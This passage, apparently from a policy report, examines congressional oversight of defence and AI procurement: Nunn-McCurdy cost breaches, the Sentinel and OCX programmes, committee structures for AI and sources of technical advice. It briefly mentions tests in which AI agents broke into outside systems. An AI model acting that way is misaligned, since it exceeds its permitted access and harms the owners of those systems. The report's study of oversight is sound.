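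After a critical breach, the defence secretary must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing it with reduced requirements, and of reasonable alternatives. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4376 Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, the secretary must then end the programme unless he or she certifies to Congress, within 60 days of the cost report's due date, that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the programme matters more than those that will lose funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control its costs.

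The FY2026 NDAA did change which programmes Nunn-McCurdy covers. The rule applies only to "major defense acquisition programs". A programme now qualifies if the Pentagon expects it to need more than $1 billion for research and testing or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. The old limits were $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, so part of the increase is inflation. The secretary can also designate a smaller programme. PolicyRisk's *§4201 Major Defense Acquisition Programs* lists the exclusions, which matter more for AI. Programmes on the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and fielding pathway were already excluded, and the 2025 act added software bought on a special software pathway. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the section on that pathway, such software becomes a major programme only if a senior acquisition official designates it as one. The Pentagon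 could therefore spend billions of dollars on an AI system that Nunn-McCurdy doesn't cover.

Unit cost can also mislead. Suppose a programme spends $10 billion on development and plans to buy 100 aircraft at $100 million each. The total is $20 billion, or $200 million per aircraft. If Congress then halves the order, the total falls to $15 billion but the unit cost rises to $300 million. This 50 per cent increase counts as a critical breach, even though the programme costs less overall and has not been mismanaged. The Congressional Research Service found that cuts in quantity directly caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021.

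Breaches seldom end a programme. *Fact Sheet*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counts 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, only one of which led to cancellation. Its figures come from *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* by Schwartz and O'Connor (2016). Breaches have also become less common. The Congressional Research Service reports 12 significant and 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012, an average of 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. The fall followed the 2009 law that tightened early decisions on major weapons. It does not prove that costs are under control, because some expensive programmes have moved to pathways where the rule does not apply.

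The low rate of cancellation has led to proposals for a stricter rule. POGO's *Weekly Spotlight* (2025) describes one that would automatically cancel a programme after its second critical breach. That would create urgency, but it could also cancel a sound programme because Congress had reduced the order. POGO's fact sheet proposes what seems a better rule, requiring congressional approval for any programme that continues after several critical breaches. Members would then have to vote openly for the programme instead of receiving the secretary's certificate. A more modest House bill, described in Congress.wiki's *H.R. 4372* (2025), would give officials 30 days from a unit cost report to determine whether a breach has occurred.

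### Sentinel

The Air Force began developing the Sentinel missile in 2020 to replace the Minuteman III, which is about 50 years old and forms the land-based part of the US nuclear deterrent. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a June report to a House subcommittee, gives an estimated acquisition cost of more than $129 billion as of June 2025, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate.

The first estimate was therefore about $94 billion, and the cost has grown by roughly 37 per cent. If the number of missiles stays the same, unit cost grows by the same proportion. That growth is well above the 25 per cent limit for the current baseline, but below the 50 per cent limit for the original one. Exceeding either limit is a critical breach, and the Air Force reported one to Congress in January 2024.

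Sentinel's cost grew mainly because the Air Force had approved an estimate before it understood what it was building. Sentinel needs silos, launch centres and communications as well as missiles. According to Breaking Defense, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said officials had known too little about this ground segment to produce a good estimate. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, added that the growth had come to light because engineers had since developed the ground design further.

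Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the Pentagon certified the Sentinel programme in July 2024 and said a restructured version could cost $140.9 billion. That estimate is older than GAO's figure of $129 billion, so the $12 billion difference does not show further cost growth. The estimate is also provisional. In a separate 2026 report, GAO gives the Air Force's estimate as at least $141 billion and says the actual cost is uncertain.

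Under the restructuring, the Air Force now plans to build new silos to avoid the unpredictable cost of digging up and refitting 450 old ones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*. It expects a first capability in the early 2030s. In April 2026 General Dale White, who runs the programme, told senators that the restructuring would finish that year and that the first flight test from a launch pad would follow in 2027, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports. But officials had said in February that a new cost estimate would not arrive until the end of the year. Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) reports that White hoped to predict the funding accurately.

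The rule worked fairly well for getting information. It forced the Pentagon to find the cause of the cost growth, look at alternatives and reconsider the design. Its threat of cancellation was much weaker, because few people in Washington would give up land-based nuclear missiles over a cost overrun, and the secretary who decides whether to cancel runs the department that is buying them. The Air Force has also kept working for more than two years without a firm new cost estimate. Once it has one, officials will measure later growth from that higher figure.

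### OCX

The Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, was a software-heavy programme to replace the ground system that controls the GPS satellites. It resembles an AI purchase more than a missile purchase does, and its oversight failed more clearly.

OCX's problems were known for years before the programme ended. In 2016 it had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach, and the Pentagon certified it to continue. In 2019 GAO found that the programme was not taking in feedback from its future users. The list of unresolved problems was growing, and some threatened to delay the system further or make it unsuitable for operations. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancellation, and in April 2026 the Space Force ended the programme because it had little confidence that OCX could deliver enough in time. By then, according to GAO, OCX had been in development for more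 than 13 years and had cost over $7 billion.

The Space Force will upgrade the old ground system instead. Without OCX, it cannot fully use the advanced functions of satellites already in orbit, so the country has lost part of the satellites' value as well as the money spent on OCX.

The defence secretary could have stopped OCX earlier by refusing to certify it in 2016, and the appropriations committees could have cut its funding in any year. But the military did need a new control system, and after several years of spending, one more year can look cheaper than starting again. Persisting also sometimes works. The F-35 programme finished its original development phase more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan, but it produced a working fighter. Members of Congress had no simple way to tell whether OCX would eventually work too.

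They could, however, have asked each year what it would cost to improve the old system instead. GAO's account does not show whether this would have been a good option in 2016 or 2019. But a committee that hears only about a programme's recovery plans will probably keep approving them, because it has nothing to compare them with. GAO calls this pattern "failing slow", in which officials keep funding plans to meet requirements they already know they cannot meet.

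### GAO's findings in 2026

GAO's annual assessment is a better guide to how the Pentagon's programmes usually go than OCX and Sentinel, which are extreme cases. GAO examined 104 of the costliest programmes between April 2025 and July 2026: 75 major programmes, 23 on the rapid pathway and six that had not formally begun. It used the Pentagon's cost and schedule data and sent questionnaires to 72 programmes.

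The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on the 104 programmes. That figure excludes classified programmes and the cost of operating the weapons. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 reported increases over the year. The average time from the start of a major programme to a first capability rose to just over 12 years. The average a year earlier was almost 12 years, according to *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson, 2026), which summarises the previous audit.

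Even the 12-year average is probably too optimistic. It leaves out six programmes with no new delivery date, most of them because they are so late that they are setting new baselines. Another eight have postponed tests or production decisions without moving the delivery dates that depend on them. The 43 major programmes that have already delivered took about 11 years on average.

The rapid pathway, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition, was meant to do better. It lets a programme skip much of the usual process if it can produce a prototype or field a system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology. GAO uses a nine-point technology readiness scale and generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 started with technologies at level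 3 or 4, which is closer to laboratory work. Some programme offices also did not know which technologies they depended on. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after joining the pathway.

Contractors do not always judge the maturity of their technologies reliably. The programme office for an Army air-defence missile found some technologies less mature than the two contractors had reported, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. Officials were not certain why, but suggested that the companies might have interpreted the maturity scale less strictly.

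The GAO auditors recommended that programmes either begin the rapid pathway with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, but it has not fully carried out many earlier GAO recommendations that it also agreed with.

### Rules, incentives or weak plans

In its June report, GAO attributes slow weapons delivery more to weak business cases than to the rules that reformers usually blame. A weak business case means that a programme begins without a realistic match between the need, the technology, the money and the time available. GAO partly agrees with the reformers, criticising overly prescriptive requirements and a process that fixes cost, schedule and performance years before engineers know what is possible.

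Incentives help explain why officials accept weak cases. Officials have to secure long-term funding before they understand a programme well, and they risk losing money they do not commit quickly. According to GAO, the Pentagon too often measures success by money spent. The Navy, for example, exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six frigates before it had finished the basic design. It later ended work on four of them, and the other two are under review. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs, and most will go into storage.

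The rapid pathway offers a test of the theory that rules are to blame, though only a rough one because the Pentagon did not assign programmes to it at random. The pathway removed many rules, but nearly half the programmes began with technology that was not ready, and several ended without a system that troops could use. Having fewer rules may well have saved time, but it did not stop officials from starting too early. The F-15EX fighter, for example, began with mature technology and reached full production within five years, but it was a new version of an old aircraft and would probably have been easier to build under any rules.

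GAO's alternative is to copy leading companies, which reassess each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until a basic version works. A weakness in the evidence is that GAO chose the 14 companies largely for their reputation for innovation and their financial success, so its study cannot show whether unsuccessful companies used the same methods. The Air Force also cannot drop nuclear deterrence the way a company can drop a product that stops making commercial sense.

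A 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, made a better comparison, between Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth and those with the least. The Congressional Research Service reports that the worst programmes had typically received approval for full development too early and had poor acquisition strategies. That fits Sentinel and the frigate. The Pentagon's reports are less helpful about causes, since some attribute a breach only to cost growth.

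The best-supported conclusion is therefore that committing a lot of money before the technology and the plan are ready tends to cause problems later. The evidence about why officials do this is less certain because it comes mostly from audits of individual cases. But Congress controls some of the incentives. It sets the deadlines for spending money, and its members often prefer announcing a contract to announcing a delay.

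### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress and the Pentagon have both tried to speed up buying. Senator Roger Wicker's FoRGED Act, first drafted in 2024, was meant to remove many old requirements. The draft would have repealed the law that requires GAO's annual weapons assessment, although that law was still in force in July 2026. The House Armed Services Committee followed in June 2025 with the *SPEED Act*, which was meant to tie acquisition more closely to what the armed forces need.

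The FY2026 NDAA took up ideas from both. It created portfolio acquisition executives, officials who each run a group of related programmes and have authority over their plans and budgets. These executives must develop weapons in repeated short cycles, and they can change or end a project that is not working. The act also favours commercial products and, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*, removes barriers to services sold by subscription. The summary gives the example of satellite images from private companies, and developers commonly sell AI models in the same way.

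In November 2025 the Pentagon published its Acquisition Transformation Strategy, and the defence secretary ordered the end of the Pentagon's central system for approving weapons requirements. The Pentagon also plans to manage weapons in portfolios, and it wants modular designs so that the services can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. GAO notes that the strategy includes technology plans as a check on rapid programmes, but says that readiness assessments during rapid prototyping could focus solely on whether the parts work together. That could let an immature part through, which is the problem GAO found in 18 of 40 programmes.

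It is too early to judge the results. GAO said in June that it had not yet seen any. Some of the NDAA's provisions also need new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*.

Portfolios could make it easier to end a programme like OCX, because the same executive could cancel it and move the money to an alternative. But if a congressional committee sees only a portfolio's total cost, it may not notice one failing programme among successful ones. Members can give executives this freedom and still require cost and test results for each large programme.

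By 2026 some lawmakers thought that the Pentagon was not using the freedom it already had. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate bills as they stood in July. The Senate described its bill as creating accountability measures for the previous year's reforms. One provision would limit travel funds until the defence secretary reported on progress in making the software pathway the normal way to buy software. Limiting travel funds is a crude way to get a report, but it is aimed at officials rather than troops or equipment. The same round of bills would abolish roughly 40 other reporting requirements. Adding some reports while abolishing others is sensible if the new ones cover results and nobody used the abolished ones.

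### Weapons and frontier AI compared

Most of these tools are designed for cases where the government pays a company to develop something over many years and then buys it. But the government usually buys frontier AI after a company has developed it for other customers too.

| | Major weapon | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | Mostly the government, before a product exists | Mostly the developer and its investors; the government pays for access and adaptation |
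| Who owns the product | The government owns the equipment, though the contractor may keep rights to designs and software | The developer usually keeps the model, and the government buys a licence or subscription |
| How often it changes | Over 12 years to a first capability, then occasional upgrades | New versions within months, sometimes without a new purchase |
| What the buyer can test before purchase | Parts and prototypes; production may begin before testing ends | The finished model, but the results may not hold for the next version or for a new use |
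| What cost growth reveals | Often a bad estimate, technical trouble or a smaller order | Often heavier use or a price change; little about whether the model is safe or useful |
| How easily the buyer can leave | With difficulty, since there is often one supplier for decades | Fairly easily at first; harder once staff, data and software depend on one model |

Of the tools used in defence acquisition, unit cost transfers worst to AI. Suppose a department pays for each task a model performs. If staff find the model useful, total spending may double while the cost per task falls. A model that gives dangerous advice may stay on budget. The department should still track spending, but Congress would learn very little from a Nunn-McCurdy percentage about whether an AI system was in trouble.

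The principle behind the rule is more useful. Officials set a limit in advance, and if a programme passes it, someone senior has to justify continuing. For AI, the limit could be a failure rate in the department's own tests, or evidence that staff were using the model for an unapproved purpose. OCX and Sentinel suggest that the person who signs the justification should not be the only one to judge it. The department should also have to present a realistic alternative, with its cost, each time.

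Baselines carry over if they describe the work rather than the product, because a baseline that names a particular model will be out of date within months. A baseline for sorting maintenance records that sets the required speed and accuracy, and the number of serious errors allowed, can outlast several models. It also lets a committee notice when a department quietly lowers its standards.

Checks on maturity matter at least as much for AI as for weapons. The air-defence missile shows why a buyer should not rely on the seller's assessment. AI buyers can often try the finished product on real work before committing much money. The Air Force, by contrast, decided in April 2026 to start producing its T-7 training jet, although most of the development testing will not finish until April 2028. An AI buyer has less excuse for committing before testing is finished, but it has to repeat the tests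 when the model or its use changes.

Independent audits can also be applied to AI, but they would need to be faster. GAO's 2026 assessment took 15 months from start to publication, longer than the gap between the releases of GPT-4o and o3. An annual report can still show whether a department tests its models and keeps an alternative available, but members need the department's current test results to judge whether the model in use is reliable.

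The Pentagon will buy some AI as part of weapons, and Congress can still oversee those purchases with its existing tools. A new aircraft that uses a frontier model to help its pilot can still be a major programme with a baseline, cost reports and a Nunn-McCurdy limit. But the model may change several times before the aircraft enters service, so Congress will need to follow the two on different schedules.

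None of the spending controls covers a developer's own investment. If a company cut its safety tests to save money or meet a release date, an audit of the Pentagon's accounts would not reveal it.

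## Organising committees, staff and technical advice

No committee in Congress is clearly responsible for AI in the way the armed services committees are for a new missile. A single AI bill can touch labour law, fraud, schools, computer security and the licensing of auditors. Different committees handle these subjects, and their chairs rarely give up jurisdiction willingly.

### One draft and up to eight committees

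In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft proposed rules for frontier developers, along with measures on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its provisions included whistleblower protection, layoff notices, the impersonation of federal officials and liquid cooling for computers.

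*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill. When a bill covers several committees' subjects, the Speaker names one committee as the lead and sends the relevant parts to the others. Any of them can then hold up the bill unless the Speaker sets a deadline. The sponsors avoided this by dividing the draft into separate bills.

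The research, standards and education bills went to the House Science Committee, which approved ten AI bills in June, none with more than one vote against. In July it approved another, on international technical standards, which would bring the total to the 11 that Saxena counts. Some of these bills were older than the draft. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors had built on earlier bipartisan legislation, so "splitting" the draft partly meant letting existing bills continue on their own. Most of the 11 were also easy to agree on, since they support research and teaching or ask the government's standards agency for voluntary guidelines. None had reached the House floor by 17 September.

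The binding duties for developers are in the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced separately on 23 July. The Speaker referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and sent some provisions to Science as well, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December. But on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. A vote on the whole package before this Congress ends therefore looks very unlikely.

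The committees will soon have new chairs. Frank Pallone is in line to lead Energy and Commerce (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*), and Zoe Lofgren is in line to lead Science. Both are ex officio co-chairs of an AI commission that House Democrats set up in 2025 (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*). That commission opposed the draft within hours of its release, so the sponsors cannot assume that either new chair will continue their predecessor's work.

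Dividing a bill also makes it harder to match duties to money. Under the original draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, would have analysed audit reports on frontier developers. The Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, but the audit provisions are in a separate bill led by Energy and Commerce. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The appropriations committees will decide how much the centre gets. For 2026, Congress gave it up to $10 million.

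### Four ways to organise the work

The same committee boundaries affect investigations. In early December 2026, House members privately questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how restricted chips had reached China. The Foreign Affairs Committee, the Intelligence Committee and a select committee on competition with China had planned to share the questioning, but the Republican majority dropped Intelligence. According to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), the majority explained that the other two committees would cover unclassified matters while Intelligence held its own classified session.

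The precaution has some basis, since a question from a member who has seen secret material can reveal it. But a Democratic spokesperson said the Intelligence chair had not formally requested the classified session. The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, argued that its regular intelligence briefings made its members the best placed to ask how buyers had evaded the controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Himes's promise to pursue the matter next year. Meanwhile, the members with the most background had no part in the first interviews.

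A legislature can organise its work on AI in four main ways, which differ a good deal in what they let members do.

| Arrangement | Report bills to the chamber | Issue subpoenas | See classified material | Last beyond one Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | Yes, on its own subjects | Yes | Depends on the subject; routine for armed services | Yes |
| Select committee | Only if the chamber grants the power, which is unusual | If the chamber grants the power | If the chamber provides for it | Usually needs renewal; the intelligence committees are permanent |
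| Joint committee | Very rarely | If its founding law or resolution grants the power | If both chambers provide for it | Yes, if a statute creates it |
| Informal caucus | No | No | Not as a body | Only while members keep it going |

Select committees can have very different powers. The House and Senate intelligence committees are select committees, yet they are permanent and write bills. The China committee can investigate and recommend, but other committees handle the bills. The China committee has still outlived the Congress that created it. Its senior Democrat had served for three years when he stepped down in January 2026, according to *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee* (2026), from the office of House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries. Anyone proposing a select committee on AI therefore needs to specify its powers.

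Congress has so far relied on informal bodies for AI. A House task force in the previous Congress had 24 members from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts, according to *Reps. Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The task force was a good way to educate members and produce recommendations, several of which became bills, but it could not take those bills through committee.

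The newest body is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which two Democrats and a Republican launched in November 2026 with more than two dozen House members. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to respond rapidly to AI failures, using members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out what happened. That could be quicker than a formal inquiry, but contacts don't have to talk, and a company facing lawsuits over an incident may say little. The caucus would then have to ask a committee to issue a subpoena.

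Informal work can also leave the public without a record. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door forums on AI with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record, and partly blame the secrecy for the failure of later AI bills. The second claim is harder to establish, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and plenty of bills fail after public hearings. The lack of a record is reason enough to object, since nobody outside the room can check what the companies told senators.

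### Should there be a new AI committee?

In early 2025, Obernolte was asking for a House select committee. He told Axios (*What we're hearing*, 2025) that existing committees feared for their jurisdiction. He said he did not mind if those committees received every bill the new one started, because he wanted only "a nucleus to get it launched".

Two Democratic senators made similar requests in September 2026. Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee beginning with the next Congress. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter that Ben Ray Luján sent afterwards. Luján argued that AI crosses the boundaries between committees and that task forces cannot build up expertise or monitor AI for years. The problem, he said, was "not a lack of congressional interest". He pointed to tests in July in which AI agents had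 broken into outside systems. His proposed committee would hold hearings, make recommendations and coordinate the other committees without replacing them.

John Hickenlooper put the idea as a question to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. In a letter of 19 November, he proposed a select committee with enough power and resources to keep pace with the technology (Sen. John Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also thought it would help establish Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That argument gives Republicans a reason to stay away from a committee that would need them, though it may have been a sensible one to make to a party leader.

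Van Hollen said he supported the idea but called for a joint committee, which is harder to create. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted to strengthen oversight by existing committees. A joint committee could save officials and companies from giving the same account to each chamber. However, the House would have to agree to it, and so would the president if Congress created it by statute.

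Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told AP that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", in a story carried by WFTV. He has an interest in protecting his committee's territory, but the objection has merit, because a committee that handles only AI could write rules for AI in banking without knowing much about banks. The objection applies mainly to a committee that would take over bills from existing committees, which Luján and Hickenlooper did not propose.

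Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics", including the subjects the new committee would cover. His reservation is fair, since Luján's letter did not detail the committee's jurisdiction or specify its membership. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea either. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

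AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create a committee. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he has not said where he stands. House Democrats were also still weighing a committee. Representative Nanette Barragán said at a conference that members disagreed about how its authority would fit with that of Energy and Commerce (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*).

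The House can decide quickly because its majority adopts the chamber's rules when the new Congress meets in January and can create select committees at the same time. The Senate would need a resolution, which opponents can filibuster. Democrats would therefore probably need some Republican support, so Cruz's opposition would still matter after he loses the chair.

The most workable version is probably a select committee with subpoena power, cleared staff and no power over bills. It could track incidents across agencies and companies, keep technical experts from one Congress to the next and pass what it learned to the committees that legislate. Incoming chairs would lose less authority to it, so they would have less reason to oppose it. The main weakness is that the other committees could ignore its recommendations. Drawing its members from those committees would help. Replacing members regularly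 would help keep the committee from becoming attached to the industry it supervised, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

Party leaders can improve coordination without creating a new body. Each standing committee in the House sends an oversight plan to the Oversight Committee after a new Congress begins, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. Party leaders could ask every committee to include its plans for AI, then compare them to see which companies would face the same questions from several committees and which risks no committee planned to examine.

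### Where technical knowledge can come from

A new committee would still need people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Congress once got this kind of advice from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study complex technologies for its committees. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. OTA produced about 750 reports over 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Some were quick responses, while others were detailed analyses costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

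Republicans stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after winning both chambers on a promise of smaller government. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, led the push. Critics also thought its longer studies often arrived too late to help with a vote, and that other bodies could do the work. OTA was cheap by federal standards, at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it could in principle revive OTA with funding and a new board.

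Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. He also thinks it would have to work differently because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. That is a serious problem for the old design, in which committee heads chose the subjects. A revived office would probably also need to answer short questions from ordinary members within days.

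GAO took on part of OTA's role in 2019 with a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a direct replacement. Members can request a GAO study in a bill. In June, for example, the Science Committee adopted an amendment that would have GAO assess liquid cooling for AI computers. Such a request has no force until the bill passes, so a committee with an urgent question about a model should ask GAO directly.

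The Congressional Research Service is better suited to quick, confidential answers. It has roughly 600 staff, but they cover everything Congress does, from farm subsidies to nuclear weapons. Its analysts can explain a developer's published test results, but they do not run their own tests. CAISI tests models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which Congress has to oversee.

Fellowships bring in people with more recent technical experience. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff. Samuel Hammond, who runs its AI policy work, says that people in Congress come to him having been told only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

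One difficulty with the fellowships is who funds them. Some critics object that they have too many links to the technology industry. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year may go easy on it without being told to. Donors with no product to sell can also have strong views. Open Philanthropy, an early funder of Horizon, also gave heavily to work on catastrophic AI risks. Funding from such a donor can affect which experts reach Congress and which risks they talk about, though it does not make a fellow's advice wrong.

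Kosar regards the fellowships as broadly positive, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress does not "just hire it itself". One reason is pay, since AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. Another is that few politicians want to tell voters that Congress needs more staff. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, from the usual civil service pay limits, so a public employer can narrow the pay gap if legislators allow it.

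When Congress doesn't pay for experts of its own, it often gets advice free from AI companies. Their briefings can be accurate and still leave out what a member most needs to know. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money, though only some of that lobbying concerned AI.

Congress should continue to use fellows, but under the same rules it would apply to any adviser with an interest. Fellows should disclose who pays their salaries, what shares they own and any promise of a future job, and should stay off matters that directly affect a former employer. Congress should fund permanent posts from its own budget, partly because a committee that depends on fellows loses much of what it has learned when they leave.

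### Using AI to read agency records

An agency can answer a committee's request with more pages than the committee's staff could read in a year. AI tools could search the documents, put events in order, compare versions of a report and detect gaps such as a missing month of test results. This would help most with ordinary oversight, where the problem is often a lack of staff time rather than a refusal to hand over documents.

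Staff can catch a false statement in the tool's summary fairly easily by checking it against the original page, but an omission is much harder to notice because they never see the page. They can measure this risk by reading a random sample of what the tool rejected. Suppose the tool rejects 195,000 of 200,000 pages as irrelevant. If staff read 300 of the rejected pages at random and find nothing important, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rejected pages matter. The tool could still have rejected almost 2,000 important pages. Staff would have to read about 3,000 rejected pages, again finding nothing important, to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent.

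Sampling works badly when an inquiry depends on one email, so staff should also search by name and date and ask witnesses which records to look for. The tool also cannot find documents that the agency withheld.

Choosing a supplier is also difficult. A committee investigating OpenAI should not rely only on an OpenAI model to decide which records are relevant, and it should not send confidential records to any company's ordinary online service. It could run a model on its own computers and check the results with another developer's model. The proposal is worth adopting for sorting and searching records if the committee takes these precautions. Staff should still read every record that the committee relies on in a report or puts to a witness.

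### How Britain and the European Parliament divide the work

The British House of Commons has a select committee for each main government department. These committees investigate and make recommendations but normally leave bills to other committees, so several can examine AI at once with less reason to fight over jurisdiction. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked for stress tests based on AI-related shocks and clearer guidance to firms. It also urged the Treasury to use its powers to bring banks' major AI and cloud suppliers under supervision. This would extend oversight to some private companies that a departmental committee cannot easily control.

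The Public Accounts Committee examines public spending across all departments. It usually starts from a report by the National Audit Office, then questions the senior civil servants responsible, makes recommendations and receives a formal reply from the government. The audit office surveyed 87 public bodies about AI and reported in 2024 that 37 per cent had deployed it. The committee published its own findings in March 2025. It found that about 28 per cent of central government systems were outdated in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones still lacked the money for repairs. Departments had published only 33 records about the algorithms they used by January 2025, despite a policy of openness.

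These findings are more about old computers and missing paperwork than frontier models, but a committee needs to know them before a department spends heavily on AI. Congress's audit office, GAO, is at least as capable, but no committee has to hold a hearing when it publishes a report. The armed services and appropriations committees could make such hearings routine for AI without a new law, by calling the responsible officials after each major GAO report and asking for a written reply to every recommendation.

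Britain also has a standing source of technical advice, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which serves both chambers. Its staff and visiting researchers write short, peer-reviewed briefings, including one in 2025 on AI in mental health care. The briefings set out the evidence without recommending a policy, which probably makes it easier for all parties to trust the office. Germany's parliament kept a body more like OTA, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

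The European Parliament helped write the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament's standing committees on the internal market and civil liberties led its work on the act. They continued to work together afterwards through a joint working group that monitors how the Commission and national governments apply the act. The group can question officials and draw attention to problems, but it cannot give orders to the Commission or AI developers.

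Members had an early dispute with the Commission in March 2025 over a draft code of practice meant to show developers how to comply with the act. Several who had negotiated the act complained that the draft made assessing some serious risks voluntary, and that this would use guidance to rewrite what legislators had agreed in law. They could protest, but the code did not need a vote of Parliament. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The delay required a new law and therefore Parliament's agreement, so members could amend or reject it.

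## Writing rules for government purchases

When the US government buys access to a frontier model, the contract sets what officials may do with it, what the developer must tell them and how easily they can switch to another model. Congress rarely sees the contract before officials sign it. Congress has most influence through the purchasing laws that officials must follow. Much in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon depended on a few words in two of those laws.

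### How the Pentagon buys

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), each worth up to $200 million. The contracts covered language models, AI agents and cloud infrastructure, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The $200 million was a ceiling, so a committee cannot use it to determine what the department spent. The Pentagon then launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors.

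In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid any use the law allows. He also accepted some loss of safety in exchange for speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

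In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They agreed to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. That deadline passed on 3 October.

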